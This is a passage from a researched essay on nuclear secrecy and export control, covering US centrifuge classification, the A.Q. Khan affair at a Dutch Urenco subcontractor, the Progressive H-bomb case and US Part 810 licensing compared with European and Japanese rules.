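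The Soviet Union released Zippe in 1956. The Atomic Energy Commission brought him to Washington the next year to describe his centrifuge work, and in 1958 recruited him to repeat it at the University of Virginia. Beams's group there already had a classified centrifuge programme, which by 1960 cost $300,000 a year. Zippe's project was unclassified, involved a simpler machine, and had cost $108,000 in total by then.

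The Atomic Energy Commission's own rules allowed early reports on centrifuge design to be published. Under the guide described in the commission's *Gas Centrifuge Method of Isotope Separation* (1960), centrifuge work was classified, but officials could release experiments on mechanical design until it became apparent that the information could help produce large quantities of uranium-235. They could therefore publish a design while they doubted that it would work. By the time it worked and they had a reason to keep it secret, the early reports were already public.

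### Estimating what other countries could do

Zippe's results led the commission to ask who else could build centrifuges. General Electric estimated that a plant could cost about $17 million after two or three years of development. The commission's staff thought that 20 to 30 countries had the skills to design and build one, apart from preparing the uranium feed.

Union Carbide, which managed the Oak Ridge laboratory, studied how hard it would be for countries to build secret plants. It grouped countries into three classes, X, Y and Z, by level of industrial development. In 1960 it concluded that building a small secret plant would not be too difficult. In 1964 it revised its estimates and considered separately what countries could do if they knew about American work.

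| Class and examples | Years needed, 1960 estimate | Without American knowledge, 1964 | With American knowledge, 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: West Germany, Sweden | 5 | 8 | 5 |
| Y: Brazil, Israel | 6.5 | 9 | 7 |
| Z: Egypt | 8, with help from a class X country | Not possible alone | 9, with foreign advisers and equipment |

The 1964 figures come closest to an official measure of how much secrecy could delay other countries. They imply that keeping American know-how secret would delay Sweden by three years and Brazil by two. The least industrialized countries, which included Pakistan, would need advisers and imported equipment as well as the documents.

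These were a contractor's forecasts, and Union Carbide's own experience suggests that a good team could work faster. According to the National Security Archive's summary of Kemp's history, no more than fifteen of the company's people learned to make every component and ran a cascade within fifteen months. But they started from the Soviet design that Zippe had already reproduced, and a test cascade is much smaller than a plant that could supply a weapons programme.

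### The agreement with Bonn and The Hague

By April 1960 the commission had stopped declassifying its centrifuge work. Its staff knew that this would do little by itself, because West Germany's programme, the most extensive they knew of, was open. German firms sold centrifuges as ordinary goods, and the commission had licensed a company in New Mexico to import seven. The staff told the State Department that there might be no real purpose in classifying American work if the Germans and the Dutch refused to cooperate.

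*The Gas Centrifuge Secret* (Burr 2015) describes how in 1954 the United States and the other Allied authorities in occupied West Germany stopped a German firm from selling three centrifuges to Brazil. Brazil got them a few years later, after the occupation had ended. By 1960 the United States could only ask West Germany for its cooperation.

Arthur Hartman, a State Department official, expected "terrible problems" because secret nuclear research in West Germany would look like weapons research, and German companies might suspect the Americans of protecting their monopoly on reactor fuel. Karl Carstens, a senior German diplomat, also worried about how secret research would look, because West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons. He suggested that scientists could regulate themselves. Wilhelm Groth, who led centrifuge research in Bonn, thought it was a bit late for state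 secrecy and expected it to discourage research and investment.

American officials visited Bonn, The Hague and London in July and found the Germans more willing to classify their research than they had expected. But each government's decision depended on the others'. German law did not let Bonn classify research that was unclassified in Britain or the Netherlands. The British objected that someone could probably build an inefficient plant from what was already public. Jacob Kistemaker, who led the Dutch programme, agreed that the Germans had published widely, but thought that unpublished know-how might be the key to restricting the technology.

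The Americans shared a guide that listed what to keep secret, including the design of plants, cascades and improved machines. Dutch and German delegations agreed to base their rules on it, according to Streefland's *Jaap Kistemaker en uraniumverrijking in Nederland 1945-1962* (2017). West Germany announced its decision in October 1960, and the Netherlands followed early in 1961. The Germans later resisted American proposals to formalise what became known as a "gentlemen's agreement".

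The effort to keep the centrifuge secret also drew public attention to it. A trade publication reported the confidential talks in August, and on 11 October the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post* put the story on their front pages. Time's *Atoms at Retail* quoted Senator Albert Gore of Tennessee as saying that weapons-grade material was now within reach of many nations.

### What the secrecy gained

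John McCone, the commission's chairman, told a closed congressional hearing in August 1960 that controlling the secret might be almost impossible, but that it was "worth trying". A State Department adviser told the hearing that the aim was to protect further developments, since information already public could not be withdrawn.

Judged by that aim, the policy did fairly well for about fifteen years. By the end of 1966, only about 600 Americans had held clearances for centrifuge information, compared with 20,000 for gaseous diffusion, the older enrichment method, and roughly half a million for nuclear weapons. Only a handful of countries had industrial centrifuge plants until the mid-1970s, when A.Q. Khan stole designs from the Dutch site of Urenco, the British, Dutch and German enrichment company. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces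 the first Pakistani machines and a later Iraqi one to early Urenco designs, so the secret work was clearly useful to other programmes.

Secrecy probably did not cause the whole delay, because few countries wanted a secret enrichment plant in those years. A commission task force acknowledged around January 1967 that a country could make significant progress from unclassified information alone. The secret designs also may not have suited beginners. Burr notes that Kemp thinks Iran could have developed its programme more effectively with the short Soviet centrifuge that Zippe had described publicly. If Kemp is right, secrecy did more to keep countries from building high-performance centrifuges than to keep them from making a first bomb.

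The 1960 reclassification also put Americans at a disadvantage. Wellerstein points out that it initially restricted them more than European scientists, who had produced the key developments.

### The hydrogen bomb article

The government has gone to court only once to stop a private party from revealing Restricted Data after a request failed. In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer, finished an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a Wisconsin magazine. Its editor, Erwin Knoll, wanted to show that secrecy was oppressive and did not make the country safer. The magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that it contained Restricted Data and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine decided to publish the article unchanged, and the government sued.

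The government argued that the article contained previously unpublished material. It also claimed a right to censor information from public sources if someone combined it in a way that would cause immediate, direct and irreparable harm. The magazine's lawyers replied that any diligent person could find the material, and that in peacetime the government could not censor the press on the basis of conjecture.

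In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (Warren, 1979), a federal district judge sided with the government in a dispute over a magazine article about the hydrogen bomb. After hearing argument, Judge Warren offered the parties mediation by a panel of weapons scientists and journalists. When that failed, he issued a preliminary injunction, to his knowledge the first of its kind against an American publication. He found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources. Bethe, whose own article the commission had cut in 1950, supported the government on this point. Warren did not think anyone could build a hydrogen bomb from the article, but he thought it could help a medium-sized country avoid "blind alleys" and build one sooner.

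Warren relied above all on what he called the "disparity of risk". He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would damage press freedom, which a country can restore, while wrongly allowing it might help to bring about a nuclear war. This reasoning compares the worst outcomes but not their likelihood, so a government could use it against almost any article about a terrible enough weapon. His point about blind alleys was stronger because he identified how the article might help a state that already had scientists and industry.

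The secret became public before the court could rule on the appeal. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator listing published sources that revealed the secret. The Department of Energy classified their letter, and seven newspapers printed it. Another newspaper printed a letter in which Charles Hansen, a private citizen, described the secret. The government then dropped the case. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) records that the case was dismissed on 1 October, and Morland's article appeared in November.

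No higher court therefore decided whether the government may stop someone from publishing Restricted Data worked out from public sources. Warren's order was only preliminary, and a district judge's ruling does not bind other courts. Officials still have the statutory power to seek an injunction, but they can expect a determined publisher to challenge it. Readers can also infer from a lawsuit that the article is probably close to the truth.

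### When and what to classify

Classifying research early protects it best, because officials cannot recall a published report. In 1940 American physicists, acting without government orders, withheld a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a reactor. German scientists got the measurement wrong, rejected graphite and spent the war short of the alternative, heavy water. Quist thinks publication might have changed the German programme significantly. The commission had a similar chance to act early after Zippe's briefing in 1957. Secrecy then would have kept his Virginia reports out of circulation, but he was free to take his knowledge back to Europe. Acting early also requires officials to restrict much research that never turns out to matter.

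A narrower rule, such as the 1960 guide's emphasis on plants, cascades and improved machines, is easier to defend to scientists and allies. It suits a subject whose basic principles are already public but whose unpublished details would save a competent team a lot of time. Officials also need to watch for new combinations of public facts, like the one in Morland's article, which a list of secret topics may not cover.

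Releasing information while controlling hardware makes most sense when a programme depends on equipment that few countries can make and inspectors can find. Many early reactor projects depended on such equipment. In 1960 the commission's staff could not be sure that centrifuge projects did, because an industrial country might make every part itself. They therefore recommended keeping new centrifuge designs secret, applying safeguards to exported machines and controlling the uranium to feed them. Wood and colleagues add that a centrifuge plant can look like any other factory, and that its operators could switch a declared civilian plant to weapons production in days.

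## Securing the workplace: A.Q. Khan's access to centrifuge designs

The Netherlands made its centrifuge research secret in 1961, but keeping it secret depended on security at the firms that did the work. In 1972 a laboratory in Amsterdam hired the Pakistani metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan to work on centrifuges for Urenco. Three years later he went home and set up the plant that enriched uranium for Pakistan's nuclear weapons.

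Urenco was then a new company. According to Bannink's *Urenco 1970‒2020*, Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany had agreed to create it in the Treaty of Almelo, which they signed on 4 March 1970. Its Dutch branch, UCN, had an enrichment plant at Almelo, near the German border, and gave much of its development work to subcontractors.

A working group of Dutch civil servants investigated the case in 1979. According to openresearch.amsterdam's *Investigative report Kahn-affair (1979)*, parliament got an edited version of their report in February 1980, and the government released the original, with names blacked out, on 22 December 2005. The file from Khan's later prosecution has disappeared, so some of the story depends on what people remembered decades afterwards.

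### A job with a low secrecy grade

Khan, born in India in 1936, moved to Pakistan in 1952 and left in 1961 to study in West Berlin. According to Time's *How another country is joining the nuclear club*, he enrolled at the technical university in Delft in 1963 and then took a doctorate in Louvain, Belgium. At Delft he befriended another metallurgy student, Henk Slebos, who later became one of his main suppliers.

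In May 1972 Khan joined the Fysisch Dynamisch Onderzoekslaboratorium (FDO), a laboratory owned by the engineering group VMF-Stork, where he studied metals for the centrifuge project. Vetting should have been the first safeguard. The Ministry of Economic Affairs graded the secrecy of each job, and the Dutch security service, the BVD, ran a check to match the grade. The ministry gave Khan's job a low grade because it did not expect his research to bring him into contact with vital information. The BVD therefore ran only a simple administrative check, which found nothing against him, according to a 1979 report by the intelligence committee of the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Verslag van de vaste Commissie voor de Inlichtingen en Veiligheidsdiensten*). The BVD also asked its Belgian counterpart, which had nothing to report.

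Even a thorough check of Khan in 1972 might have found nothing. Slijper (2007), in *Project Butter Factory*, reports that Khan is said to have first offered his services to Pakistan's prime minister in 1974, the year of India's nuclear test. If so, there may have been no plan to discover two years earlier. The larger mistake was to set the job's security grade from its description and not raise it as Khan's work changed.

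### Reports to translate

Another safeguard is the "need to know" rule, under which employees see only what their own tasks require. It did little at FDO. The secret version of the 1979 report, quoted in VPRO Argos' *Atoomspion Khan stal veel geavanceerdere Nederlandse nucleaire technologie* (2005), concluded that Khan had been able to gather all the centrifuge knowledge the firm had. A list of his assignments, attached to the report, includes work on metals, the centrifuge's drive and welded joints in the pipes of a cascade.

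The rule is hard to apply to a researcher, who may need to understand a whole machine to study one part of it. It should have been easier to apply to Khan's translation work, which had little to do with metallurgy and showed him how other departments made their parts. In the autumn of 1974 he spent two weeks translating at the Almelo plant. Someone there should have checked his clearance against the documents before he read them. In 1979 the interior minister told the Tweede Kamer committee that this visit had since come to light, so the BVD apparently didn't know about it when it investigated Khan in 1975.

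FDO also needed English versions of some of its manufacturing reports. Khan offered to have his wife translate them, and FDO accepted because this solved a practical problem. He took the reports home, including some classified as confidential. FDO should have kept them in the building, because nobody could tell what he copied once they had left it.

### The photographer's warnings

Frits Veerman, a technical photographer at FDO, told investigators that Khan had asked him in mid-1975 to photograph centrifuge drawings at Khan's home. That year Veerman twice phoned FDO's parent company anonymously and told a director's secretary that he suspected a foreign colleague. Lawyers at the Dutch interior ministry reviewed his case in *Onderzoek benadeling Veerman* (2021). They accept that he made the calls but could not establish whether he named Khan.

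FDO lacked a safe way for employees to report a colleague to someone who could act on it. Veerman knew his supervisor was on good terms with Khan. In 1976, while riding in the supervisor's car, Veerman said only in general terms that he was surprised a foreign colleague was seeing information on enrichment equipment. Veerman himself had to undergo a security investigation before he could see that information.

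Veerman gave the parent company's managers a detailed account in September 1976, with a BVD official present, but Khan had left nine months earlier. Veerman told the police in 1980 that he had warned his superiors while Khan still worked there, though the Dutch interior ministry notes that his accounts vary. Dirk van Delft, who wrote a book about Veerman, supports the core of his story but doubts that the Dutch could have stopped Khan just by taking Veerman seriously. Only the anonymous calls clearly came before Khan left, and a secretary could not have done much with them.

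FDO's later conduct would have discouraged other employees from speaking up. In mid-1977 Veerman showed its management a letter in which Khan asked him to photograph secret items. Veerman told the BVD that a director said it would be better to burn the letter, because it could harm FDO if the police found it. Veerman refused. That October FDO applied for permission to dismiss him, saying it had too little work, and he lost his job in July 1978. The Dutch whistleblowers' authority recognised him as a whistleblower in 2020 and found that his dismissal was probably connected with his reports.

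### Transfer and departure

Officials became suspicious of Khan in October 1975 because of his behaviour at Nuclex, a nuclear trade fair in Basel. A security officer from the Ministry of Economic Affairs had him moved off centrifuge work, and the BVD opened a second inquiry. By then officials were sure that he had shown unusual interest in parts of the project, but the BVD did not establish that he had obtained vital information. In December he went on leave to Pakistan and never came back, though FDO kept him on its staff until March 1976.

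The transfer ended his official access, but he had already had it for more than three years, and he probably realized from the move that he was under suspicion. Officials still had to find out which documents he had handled, recover any copies, and warn his colleagues, Urenco's suppliers and the other two governments, but they made only a limited inquiry.

Piet Hein Donner, the justice minister, defended this in a Tweede Kamer debate in January 2006. He said that prosecutors needed hard evidence of a crime, which began to appear only in 1979, when Pakistan's enrichment project became known. This explains why nobody arrested Khan in 1975, but not why FDO went on helping him, since a firm can tell its staff to stop dealing with someone without proof of a crime. A lawyer who represented FDO recalls that it sent parts to Pakistan at Khan's request while he was there, supposedly on holiday.

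Slebos was working for another Urenco subcontractor, which treated metals with explosives. His former boss, Nico Zondag, told Slijper that the firm fired Slebos in 1976 after Urenco's managers complained three times about his curiosity. Zondag also remembered Slebos showing up later with a suitcase of centrifuge drawings and inviting him to Pakistan. Zondag said he warned UCN's security staff, who suggested he go along and grab the suitcase. The suitcase story depends on Zondag's memory, but the 1979 inquiry recorded a similar lack of interest at the BVD, which considered investigating Slebos over his meeting with Khan in Basel and decided not to.

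### Who was responsible

The Ministry of Economic Affairs was responsible for the security of the centrifuge project, and the Ministry of the Interior was responsible for the quality of the vetting. Each could say it had done its part, because the BVD had run the check the grade required and Economic Affairs had received a clean result. Members of the intelligence committee complained that they could not find such a sharp division in the 1972 decree on the security services. The interior minister replied that the division came from a prime minister's instruction of 1949.

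Britain and West Germany shared Urenco's secrets with the Netherlands but had no control over Dutch vetting. The three governments had agreed on security rules, and each applied them on its own territory, a British energy minister told parliament (Hansard, 1979). In January 1980 a member of parliament asked Margaret Thatcher why the Dutch had taken four years to tell Britain about the security breaches. She did not dispute the delay, and said the Dutch inquiry had examined how far officials in The Hague understood the importance of what Khan was doing (Hansard, 1980).

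The affair became public in the spring of 1979, when Martin, a German television reporter, described how Khan had learned about secret processes at FDO and was now directing a similar project in Pakistan. A declassified American translation of his report survives. That June the three governments discussed the case, and Urenco began a security review that included its subcontractors.

### The trial

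In February 1981 the Dutch justice authorities announced a criminal inquiry into Khan, but they issued no arrest warrant because they saw no chance of extradition. An Amsterdam court tried him in his absence and sentenced him to four years in prison on 14 November 1983. The charges concerned two letters, written after he had left, in which he asked a former colleague for details of centrifuge components, according to *Dutch government withholds crucial information* (2005), a statement by the Dutch anti-arms-trade group Stop Wapenhandel. The case therefore did not cover what he took with him in 1975.

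An appeals court overturned the conviction in 1985 because the summons had gone to an address where Khan was not living. Donner later stressed that the appeal had left the substance of the judgment untouched, but this also means no higher court examined the evidence. Prosecutors decided against a new trial because Pakistan would not hand Khan over and they did not know exactly where he lived, so they might have sent the next summons to the wrong address too. They closed the case in 1986.

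### Ruud Lubbers and the CIA

In August 2005 Ruud Lubbers, who had been minister of economic affairs in 1975 and prime minister from 1982, gave Dutch radio another explanation for the lack of action. He said American intelligence had wanted the Netherlands to let Khan go so that it could follow him and learn more (Dawn, *‘Dutch let Khan go at CIA’s request’*, 2005). He said the authorities backed off again after the appeal, also at the CIA's request.

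Lubbers was in a good position to know about the events of 1975, since his ministry ran the project's security. The *New York Times* had also reported in December 2004 that the CIA had twice kept the Dutch from arresting Khan. Khan visited the Netherlands several times after he left, at least once with the approval of the head of the BVD.

The ministers who answered questions in 2006 rejected the claim. Donner said that, according to the transcript, Lubbers had only suggested that this could have happened. He added that intelligence services did not normally approach ministers of economic affairs, but he overlooked the ministry's responsibility for Urenco's secrets. Johan Remkes, the interior minister, said the security service knew of no such request. He did not deny that it had been in touch with foreign services about Khan, but refused to say whether the CIA was one of them.

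Lubbers could have raised the matter earlier, in October 1979, when he was one of the four members of the parliamentary committee that questioned the interior minister about Khan. The chairman was Joop den Uyl, who had been prime minister when Khan left. In their report, the members complained that civil servants were investigating other civil servants' mistakes, but they did not mention the CIA. They might have left a CIA request out of a public document, so the omission is only weak evidence against Lubbers's account.

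His wording is a bigger problem, because he said he had thought that Washington had the final word on the decision not to retry Khan, which sounds more like an assumption than an instruction. The claim is possible, but no document that the ministers described supports it. It also isn't needed to explain what happened in 1975, when Dutch officials still believed that Khan had held a minor job and they had no proof that he had stolen anything.

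The missing court file has added to the suspicion. Anita Leeser, the judge who had sentenced Khan, suspected that the CIA was behind its disappearance. The state archive inspectors thought it more likely that the court had destroyed the file under its normal rules, but could not rule out other explanations because there was no record of its destruction.

### What Khan took with him

In the edited report of 1980, the working group said it could not prove beyond doubt that Khan had deliberately taken secret information or passed it to a foreign power. But it thought it plausible that Pakistan had obtained sensitive enrichment knowledge through him, and that this had saved it considerable time in setting up a pilot plant. *Kamer krijgt zeer gekuiste versie van Khan-rapport*, an entry in Kernenergie in Nederland, an online history of Dutch nuclear power, quotes both findings and adds that the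 edited version left out the 4-M, the most advanced Dutch centrifuge of the time.

Argos revealed this omission in January 2005. The secret report said that Khan could have seen drawings of the 4-M, but its attachments showed that his tasks from 1975 included translating 4-M manufacturing reports and researching materials for the machine. Argos concluded that he had certainly acquired the technology. The attachments show that he handled secret information about the 4-M, but not that he copied its drawings or understood the whole machine.

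The same month, the trade publication *Nuclear Fuel* reported that inspectors had found centrifuges in Iran and Libya based on Pakistan's first model, the P-1, and that experts thought parts of the P-1 resembled the 4-M. Slijper traces the P-1 mainly to two older Dutch designs, possibly with elements of the 4-M, and Pakistan's faster P-2 to a German design whose documents Khan had translated. On this account, Pakistan probably combined several designs. The government had clearly withheld something important from parliament in 1980, but the evidence that Pakistan got a complete 4-M design is much weaker.

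Dutch ministers also disagreed about whether Khan took any blueprints. In 2004 the foreign minister, Ben Bot, wrote that the machines found in Iran and Libya strengthened the suspicion that Khan had stolen blueprints. Two years later the economic affairs minister, Laurens Jan Brinkhorst, told the Tweede Kamer that Khan had probably taken none and had mostly reconstructed what he had learned. Brinkhorst pointed out that Khan later had to ask for details, but someone with an incomplete set of drawings would also have had to ask. Whether Khan took drawings affects which safeguard could have worked, since a search at the door might find drawings but not what an engineer remembers.

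Brinkhorst thought that Khan had left with contacts at Urenco's suppliers and knowledge of what they made. Supplier names are valuable because a buyer can use them to find firms that can already make a difficult part. In 2005 the government still kept the names out of the published report, on the grounds that listing them with descriptions of components would amount to a shopping list.

Khan also had over three years of experience with centrifuge materials, which would have helped him judge whether a delivered part was good enough.

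### What Pakistan still had to buy and learn

Khan's requests after he left the Netherlands fit Union Carbide's 1964 forecast that a country like Pakistan would need foreign advisers and equipment as well as documents.

| Date | What Khan or Pakistan sought | What this suggests was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Soon after December 1975 | Parts from FDO | Finished components |
| Late 1976 | Slebos's help in Pakistan | Experience in solving technical problems |
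| From early 1977 | Electronics and construction materials from Slebos | Industrial supplies |
| Mid-1977 | Photographs of secret items from Veerman | Details of the design |
| By 1978 | British power equipment, bought through a German firm | Electrical supply for the machines |
| Early 1980s | Chinese technicians at the enrichment plant | Experience in running a plant |

The designs saved Pakistan from working out for itself what kind of machine to build, but it still had to obtain the parts, assemble them and find out why machines failed. Slebos, who had repaired ships for the Dutch navy, said that his work for Khan began with technical problems the two metallurgists looked at together and the business came later. The 1980 report's description of the time saved as "considerable" therefore seems reasonable. The working group gave no number of years, and nobody can observe how long Pakistan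 would have taken without Khan.

The managing director of Uranit, the German partner in the Almelo project, similarly told Martin that a country able to build a car could also develop at least a primitive centrifuge, and that buying parts abroad would only speed this up. His view agrees with Kemp's later histories of small centrifuge teams, but he also had an interest in playing down the damage because Khan had compromised his company's project.

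After the designs leaked, export controls could still have slowed Pakistan because it needed so many goods, but governments were slow to use them. Pakistan's embassy said the British power equipment was for a textile mill. Britain tightened its export rules after Frank Allaun, a Labour member of parliament, questioned the sale, but some of the equipment had already gone. Pakistan also got 6,500 specially hardened tubes from the Netherlands. *The Khan Affair* (1980), a diplomatic cable from the US Embassy in The Hague, reported on the firm that supplied them. *A.Q. Khan, Urenco and the proliferation of nuclear weapons technology* (Boer, van der Keur and colleagues, 2004) attributes Khan's success partly to former teachers and colleagues, some of whom helped him without realising it.

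In 1979 Dutch inspectors checked UCN's suppliers for deals with Pakistan. They found one company and one person who might have supplied sensitive goods. Prosecutors took both to court and won one conviction. Slebos was sentenced for illegal exports in 1985 and again in December 2005, when he received a year in prison, with eight months suspended. By his own account he had supplied Pakistan's programme for almost three decades.

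### From Pakistan to Iran, Libya and North Korea

In October 2003 the authorities seized five containers of enrichment equipment from a ship on its way to Libya. In January 2004 the Dutch government acknowledged that Iran had Urenco technology from the 1970s, and said there were signs that Pakistan, Libya and North Korea had it too. The next month Khan confessed to selling nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. The physical evidence is strongest for Iran and Libya, where inspectors could examine the machines. Pakistan's president pardoned Khan but confined him to his house, so neither the IAEA nor the United States could question him about what he had taken from the Netherlands or sold.

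## Licensing technical assistance and technology exports

Henk Slebos sold A.Q. Khan technical help as well as goods. An American who wanted to give a foreign enrichment plant the same kind of help would need authorisation from the US energy secretary, even if the information was unclassified. Without such authorisation, the Atomic Energy Act forbids people under US jurisdiction to take part, directly or indirectly, in producing plutonium or enriched uranium abroad. The Department of Energy applies this rule through its Part 810 regulation.

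### What Part 810 covers

Part 810 applies to civilian power reactors because they produce plutonium as they run. It also covers enrichment, reprocessing, fuel fabrication and heavy water. The regulation's definition of technology, as reproduced on CustomsMobile, resembles the Nuclear Suppliers Group's but also includes algorithms and computer codes. The regulation exempts uranium mining, most fusion work, public information and research that scientists would ordinarily publish.

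In a power plant, the rule covers technology for the reactor vessel, the equipment that controls the reactor's power, and most equipment in contact with its primary coolant. It does not cover diesel generators or the switchyard. The Department of Energy's *Part 810 Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the steam generator in a pressurised-water reactor is covered. The turbine in a boiling-water reactor is excluded because it stands outside the containment building, even though its steam comes straight from the reactor's coolant.

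The same guidance restricts experts who work from public sources more than the NSG guidelines do. An engineer may share published information freely, but she may need authorisation to share her own unpublished analysis of it.

Exporters used to have little written guidance of this kind. *Nuclear Commerce* (2014), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, describes a university that applied for permission to develop a course on running a nuclear power plant. After five weeks the department asked for the résumés of the foreigners involved, although the regulation did not mention résumés. Four weeks later it told the university that the course needed no specific authorisation. One company told the auditors that firms had an incentive not to ask, because asking could mean waiting for a licence and a firm that went ahead without asking could later blame the regulation's vague wording.

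### One engineer, two countries

Suppose a foreign company that is building a power reactor offers to hire an American engineer with her own consultancy to advise on testing the main coolant pumps. She would draw on unpublished experience, so Part 810 applies.

The energy secretary has given a "general authorisation" for most reactor assistance to listed destinations, so such work can start at once in Thailand, for example. A country's chances of joining the list depend on its non-proliferation record, its nuclear trade with the United States, and whether the two countries have a nuclear cooperation agreement, known as a 123 agreement. The Federal Register's *Assistance to Foreign Atomic Energy Activities* (2025) added the Philippines and Singapore, and the Department of Energy (2026) announced that Thailand's addition had brought the list to 51 destinations.

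Within 30 days of starting, the engineer must tell the department who she and her client are, what she is doing and where, and when she expects to finish. She must also confirm that her client has agreed not to pass the technology on to anyone outside the general authorisation without the department's written approval.

If the reactor is in China, which is not on the list, she needs a "specific authorisation" before giving any advice. Her application must describe the client, the site, the work and its value, and disclose any foreign ownership of her firm. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs Part 810 for the department, analyses the application and sends it to other agencies. The State Department must agree to the export. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and the Departments of Commerce and Defense give their views, and for China and Russia the Office of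 the Director of National Intelligence also carries out a review.

The State Department also asks the Chinese government for written assurances that it will use the technology only for peaceful purposes and will not pass it to another country without American consent. The engineer cannot provide these assurances herself, even if her client is trustworthy.

The energy secretary then decides whether the work would be "inimical to the interest of the United States". The eCFR's *Grant of specific authorization*, the government's online text of the rule, lists ten factors to consider. Most concern the country's treaties, safeguards and record. Two concern how much the knowledge would add to what the country can already do and whether the country could get comparable help elsewhere. These two matter a great deal in Stewart's model, because advice saves a programme little time if its engineers already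 have the skill or can get it from another supplier.

If the secretary approves, the engineer reports when she starts and when she finishes. GAO found that nearly all the authorisations it examined also required the exporter to submit regular progress reports and to get permission before sharing the technology with any new company or person.

The engineer could not use the general authorization for unlisted countries in the eCFR's *Generally authorized activities*, because her client's reactor is still under construction. The authorization covers operational safety advice to existing reactors under international safeguards, if the department approves within 45 days of her notice. Even then she would have to wait for written approval, because the department's silence does not count as consent.

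Enrichment, reprocessing and heavy-water technology need specific authorisation for every country, including Thailand. For enrichment, the conditions closely follow the NSG's 2011 rules.

Working through another American firm doesn't remove the engineer's responsibility. Training slides from the Department of Energy (2019) describe a consultant who thought he needed no authorisation because his direct client was a US company, although that company was advising a foreign one. The department advises consultants in this position to get a copy of the company's authorisation and check that it covers their own work.

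### Licences for the equipment

The engineer's authorisation would not cover exporting a pump, because the NRC licenses exports of reactor equipment. The Commerce Department licenses exports of turbines, generators and machine tools, and of the technology for them, so one reactor sale may need approvals from three agencies.

The NRC can't license the export of a reactor to a country without a 123 agreement. For the Department of Energy, such an agreement is only one factor in a Part 810 decision, so American companies can share design information and compete for a contract years before they could deliver a reactor.

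### The wait for an answer

Companies that sell reactors have complained about delays for decades. The figures below come from GAO, the Energy Department and the Nuclear Energy Institute, the American industry's trade association, and they don't all measure the same thing.

| Period | Time for a specific authorisation | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 130 days | Average |
| 2008–2013 | 71, 105 and 125 days | Median for each of three stages |
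| Fiscal 2017 | At least 13 months | Average implied by the 2018 figures |
| Fiscal 2018 | 8 months | Average for approved applications |
| Fiscal 2020 | 9 months | Average for approved applications |

GAO divided the process into three stages, which were the department's initial analysis, the review by other agencies, and the department's final review. The median times for the stages add up to about ten months, but this sum is only a rough guide to the median total time. The department aimed to finish each of the first two stages within 30 days, but missed that target for 80 of 89 applications in the first stage and 85 in the second.

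The Nuclear Energy Institute's *New Study Calls for Reforms to Speed Up Nuclear Exports* cites a Nuclear Innovation Alliance study that put the average licensing time at almost 400 days, up from 130 in the 1990s. According to the institute's *Momentum Builds for Nuclear Export Control Reform*, other leading suppliers take between five weeks and three months. One American exporter told GAO that its Chinese clients had advised it not to bid if it would need a specific authorisation.

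The Department of Energy replies that its reviews have become faster and that other governments cause the worst delays. Its *Transfers of Civil Nuclear Technology* (2019) reported an average processing time of eight months in fiscal 2018, over 40 percent less than the year before, after officials removed duplicate reviews and ran others concurrently. That implies an average of at least 13 months in fiscal 2017, so the industry's figure of almost 400 days was about right for that year but soon out of date.

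The Department of Energy's *Transfers of Civil Nuclear Technology* (2021) reports an average processing time of nine months for fiscal 2020 and attributes the most significant delays to slow assurances from foreign governments. When an American exporter wanted to send a computer program to a Chinese university for teaching and research, the review by other agencies took 645 days, mostly because of the wait for China's assurance. In 2010 the State Department shortened such waits for the United Arab Emirates by agreeing on standard wording, so the country did not have to negotiate the text for each application.

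But waiting for assurances from foreign governments can't explain the length of the department's own final review, which was the longest stage in GAO's figures. The median final review took 285 days even for cases involving foreign employees in the United States, which need no government assurances because the employees give their own in writing.

The nine-month average also leaves out the time before the department has all the information it needs, and it covers only approved applications. In fiscal 2020 the department approved 15 applications and denied four, while applicants withdrew ten. Some of those applicants may have given up because of the delay, and others may have expected a refusal. The four denials are notable because GAO found none between 2008 and 2013.

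In May 2025 President Trump ordered the department to decide each application within 30 days. According to the Federal Register's *Deploying Advanced Nuclear Reactor Technologies for National Security* (2025), the 30 days start only after the department has finished its analysis, and exclude time spent waiting for the State Department or a foreign government. An applicant could therefore wait most of a year without the department missing its deadline. The order could still shorten the wait meaningfully because the deadline applies to the final review.

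### Rules in Europe and Japan

Under the European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation, the licensing rules for sharing nuclear technology depend on how it is shared. An exporter who emails listed nuclear technology to a country outside the EU, or reads it out over the telephone, needs an export licence from a national authority. Explaining it in person abroad counts as technical assistance, which needs a licence only if it relates to a listed item and the authority has told the provider that the item may be for a weapon of mass destruction or certain military uses. A provider who knows of such a purpose must tell the authority, which then decides whether to require a licence.

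Under these rules, a French engineer giving the same advice as the American in China might not need a licence for what she said at the site, but would need one to email the client controlled design data. This makes ordinary consulting easier, but relies more on the engineer's honesty and on what intelligence agencies know about the client. National governments may add stricter rules, such as requiring a licence when the provider merely suspects a weapons purpose.

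The EU regulation covers technical assistance that Europeans give while abroad, or in Europe to temporary visitors from other countries. It exempts public information, basic research and assistance to a short list of close partners, including the United States and Japan. It also exempts the minimum help needed to install, operate, maintain or repair an item that already has an export licence.

Japan's system is closer to the American one in that it requires permission even when there is no sign of a weapons purpose. Its Foreign Exchange and Foreign Trade Act requires a licence from the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry to provide listed technology abroad, whether in a document or through training. The same ministry licenses the goods, and its standard processing time is up to 90 days. A Japanese supplier therefore knows roughly how long to allow. American companies told GAO they valued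 this predictability as much as speed.

### The prosecution of Allen Ho

Szuhsiung "Allen" Ho, a Taiwanese-born engineer and American citizen, ran a consulting firm in Delaware and worked for China General Nuclear Power (CGN), a Chinese state company. According to the Justice Department, he recruited American experts from 1997 to 2016 to help CGN with a small reactor, nuclear fuel, instruments inside the reactor core and the checking of computer codes. None of this had the required authorisation. Prosecutors said the aim was to help CGN design and make reactor components more quickly and with less spending on research.

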